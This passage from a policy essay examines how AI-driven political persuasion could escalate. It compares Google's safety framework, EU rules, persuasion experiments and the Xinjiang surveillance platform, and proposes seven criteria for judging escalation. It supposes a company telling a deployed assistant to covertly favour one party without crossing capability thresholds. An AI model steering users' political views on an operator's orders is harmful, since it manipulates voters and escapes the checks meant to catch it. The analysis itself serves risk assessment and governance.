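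When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable for release, it also considers which other models are publicly available. If a similar model with weak safeguards is already out, one more release probably adds little risk. But judging releases one at a time can hide the combined effect of all of them. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and someone planning misuse needs only one. The first release raises expected harm by 100 units. The next three add nothing, so each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference. Expected harm would fall by 100 units only if all four withdrew. Google recognises the problem in its framework, which says its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole industry applies them.

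A company can also move the threshold by changing how it assesses models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's biological alert threshold in 2025. Google then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm than on capability alone, and judged that the later Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. The revision may have been an improvement, and Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. But anyone who compared only the two verdicts might have thought the danger had fallen.

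### Seven criteria

The criteria below combine these standards with the evidence on platforms, states and coups. No company or law uses the whole list. Each criterion concerns a change from a stated baseline.

1. Effect in the field: the system influences people in ordinary life, where they can ignore it and hear from its opponents.
2. Change in behaviour: people act differently, for example by voting, fighting or staying away from a protest. Google's level and Article 5 both include this.
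3. Durability: the effect lasts until the decision that matters, or the operator can keep renewing it.
4. Reach: the system influences either a large population or the few people whose decisions matter most, as in the EU's Code.
5. Failure of counter-measures: warnings, corrections, rival campaigns and outside audits no longer reduce the effect much. Google's case for modest security assumes that such defences work.
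6. Concentration of control: a few people can direct the system without needing others who might refuse or leak the plan.
7. Reversibility: people cannot undo the harm by ordinary means such as an election or a court case. OpenAI's test for irremediable harm is similar.

Counting how many criteria a system meets would be misleading. A system that reaches an enormous number of people is harmless if it has no effect on them, and a strong effect on many people may be correctable if opponents can expose it and voters can remove whoever benefits. Some criteria matter only for certain routes to catastrophe. For example, durability hardly matters for a false alarm that starts a war, because the alarm has to deceive a leader for only an hour.

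| Criterion | AI Security Institute result | Eight-week experiment | Engagement ranking | Xinjiang platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the field | Not tested | Close to zero | Small shift in opinion on X | Mass detention, though the platform's own share is unclear |
| Change in behaviour | Larger gifts to charity | Not shown | More use of X, more conservative accounts followed | Forced by the police |
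| Durability | Mostly gone after 5 to 10 months | No clear effect to last | Seven weeks without the algorithm made little difference | As long as the police enforce it |
| Reach | Only people who start a conversation | Any user who raises the topic | Very large audiences | About 13 million people |
| Failure of counter-measures | Not tested here, but warnings helped in other studies | Not tested | Auditors can detect a broad slant, but probably not a narrow one | Avoiding the system can itself arouse suspicion |
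| Concentration of control | Low, since many people can run such a model | High if one company runs a popular assistant | High, since the owner sets the weights | Very high, since one government runs it |
| Reversibility | Opinions mostly returned | No clear effect to reverse | Partial, since users can unfollow accounts | Low, since nobody can restore lost lives or years |

The AI Security Institute's result is a large advance in capability, and it could become an escalation if an operator found an easy way to start conversations just before an important decision. The eight-week experiment is evidence that waiting for users to raise a subject does not achieve this. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that steers the conversation, so it lowers the estimated risk but does not rule out this kind of escalation.

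Engagement-ranking systems already have wide reach and concentrated control. Their measured effects are small, and published experiments have not shown that anyone deliberately used a ranking algorithm to change political opinions. If an owner began doing so, the risk would increase even if the first effects were modest, because feedback on how users responded could make later attempts more effective.

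The Xinjiang platform is the strongest candidate for an escalation that has already happened. The size of the escalation depends on how many people the authorities would have detained without the platform, which is probably a great many. But the platform let them act on details that few local officials could have collected for a whole population. If it accounted for even a small share of the detentions, that would be thousands of people.

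### What a capability threshold misses

A model can become much more dangerous without becoming more capable. In the earlier texting example, 6,000 conversations led 240 voters in a million to switch candidates. If a popular assistant held the same conversation with 420,000 of those voters, 16,800 would switch. That is 70 times as many, yet a laboratory test would give the same result for both models. Kalla's experiment suggests that a covert assistant would persuade far fewer voters than this, but a capability test would not detect that difference either, because it also comes from how the model is deployed.

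Google reassesses a new version of a model when it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Changing a model's political instructions need not meet either condition. The framework considers the scale of a release mainly when judging safeguards for a model that has already reached a capability threshold. A company could therefore connect an existing model to people's emails, give it to hundreds of millions more users and tell it to favour one party without reaching a threshold. Monitoring after release might reveal the harm, provided the monitors were free to report what their employer had done.

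A change of ownership is harder still to capture. A feed's algorithm may stay the same after a sale, but the new owner may have political aims that the old one lacked. A government can similarly gain control by passing a law that forces a company to hand over its data. In Xinjiang, much of the surveillance system's power came from combining many sources of data and from police who would act on the results. Neither depended on a language model whose persuasiveness could be tested.

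Some laws already impose duties based on a platform's reach. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks to elections and public debate, including those from its recommendation algorithm, and undergo an independent audit. Unlike Google's manipulation level, the law covers an owner who changes a feed's weights. But auditors would still have to find the change, and they would need the company's records to learn who ordered it and why.
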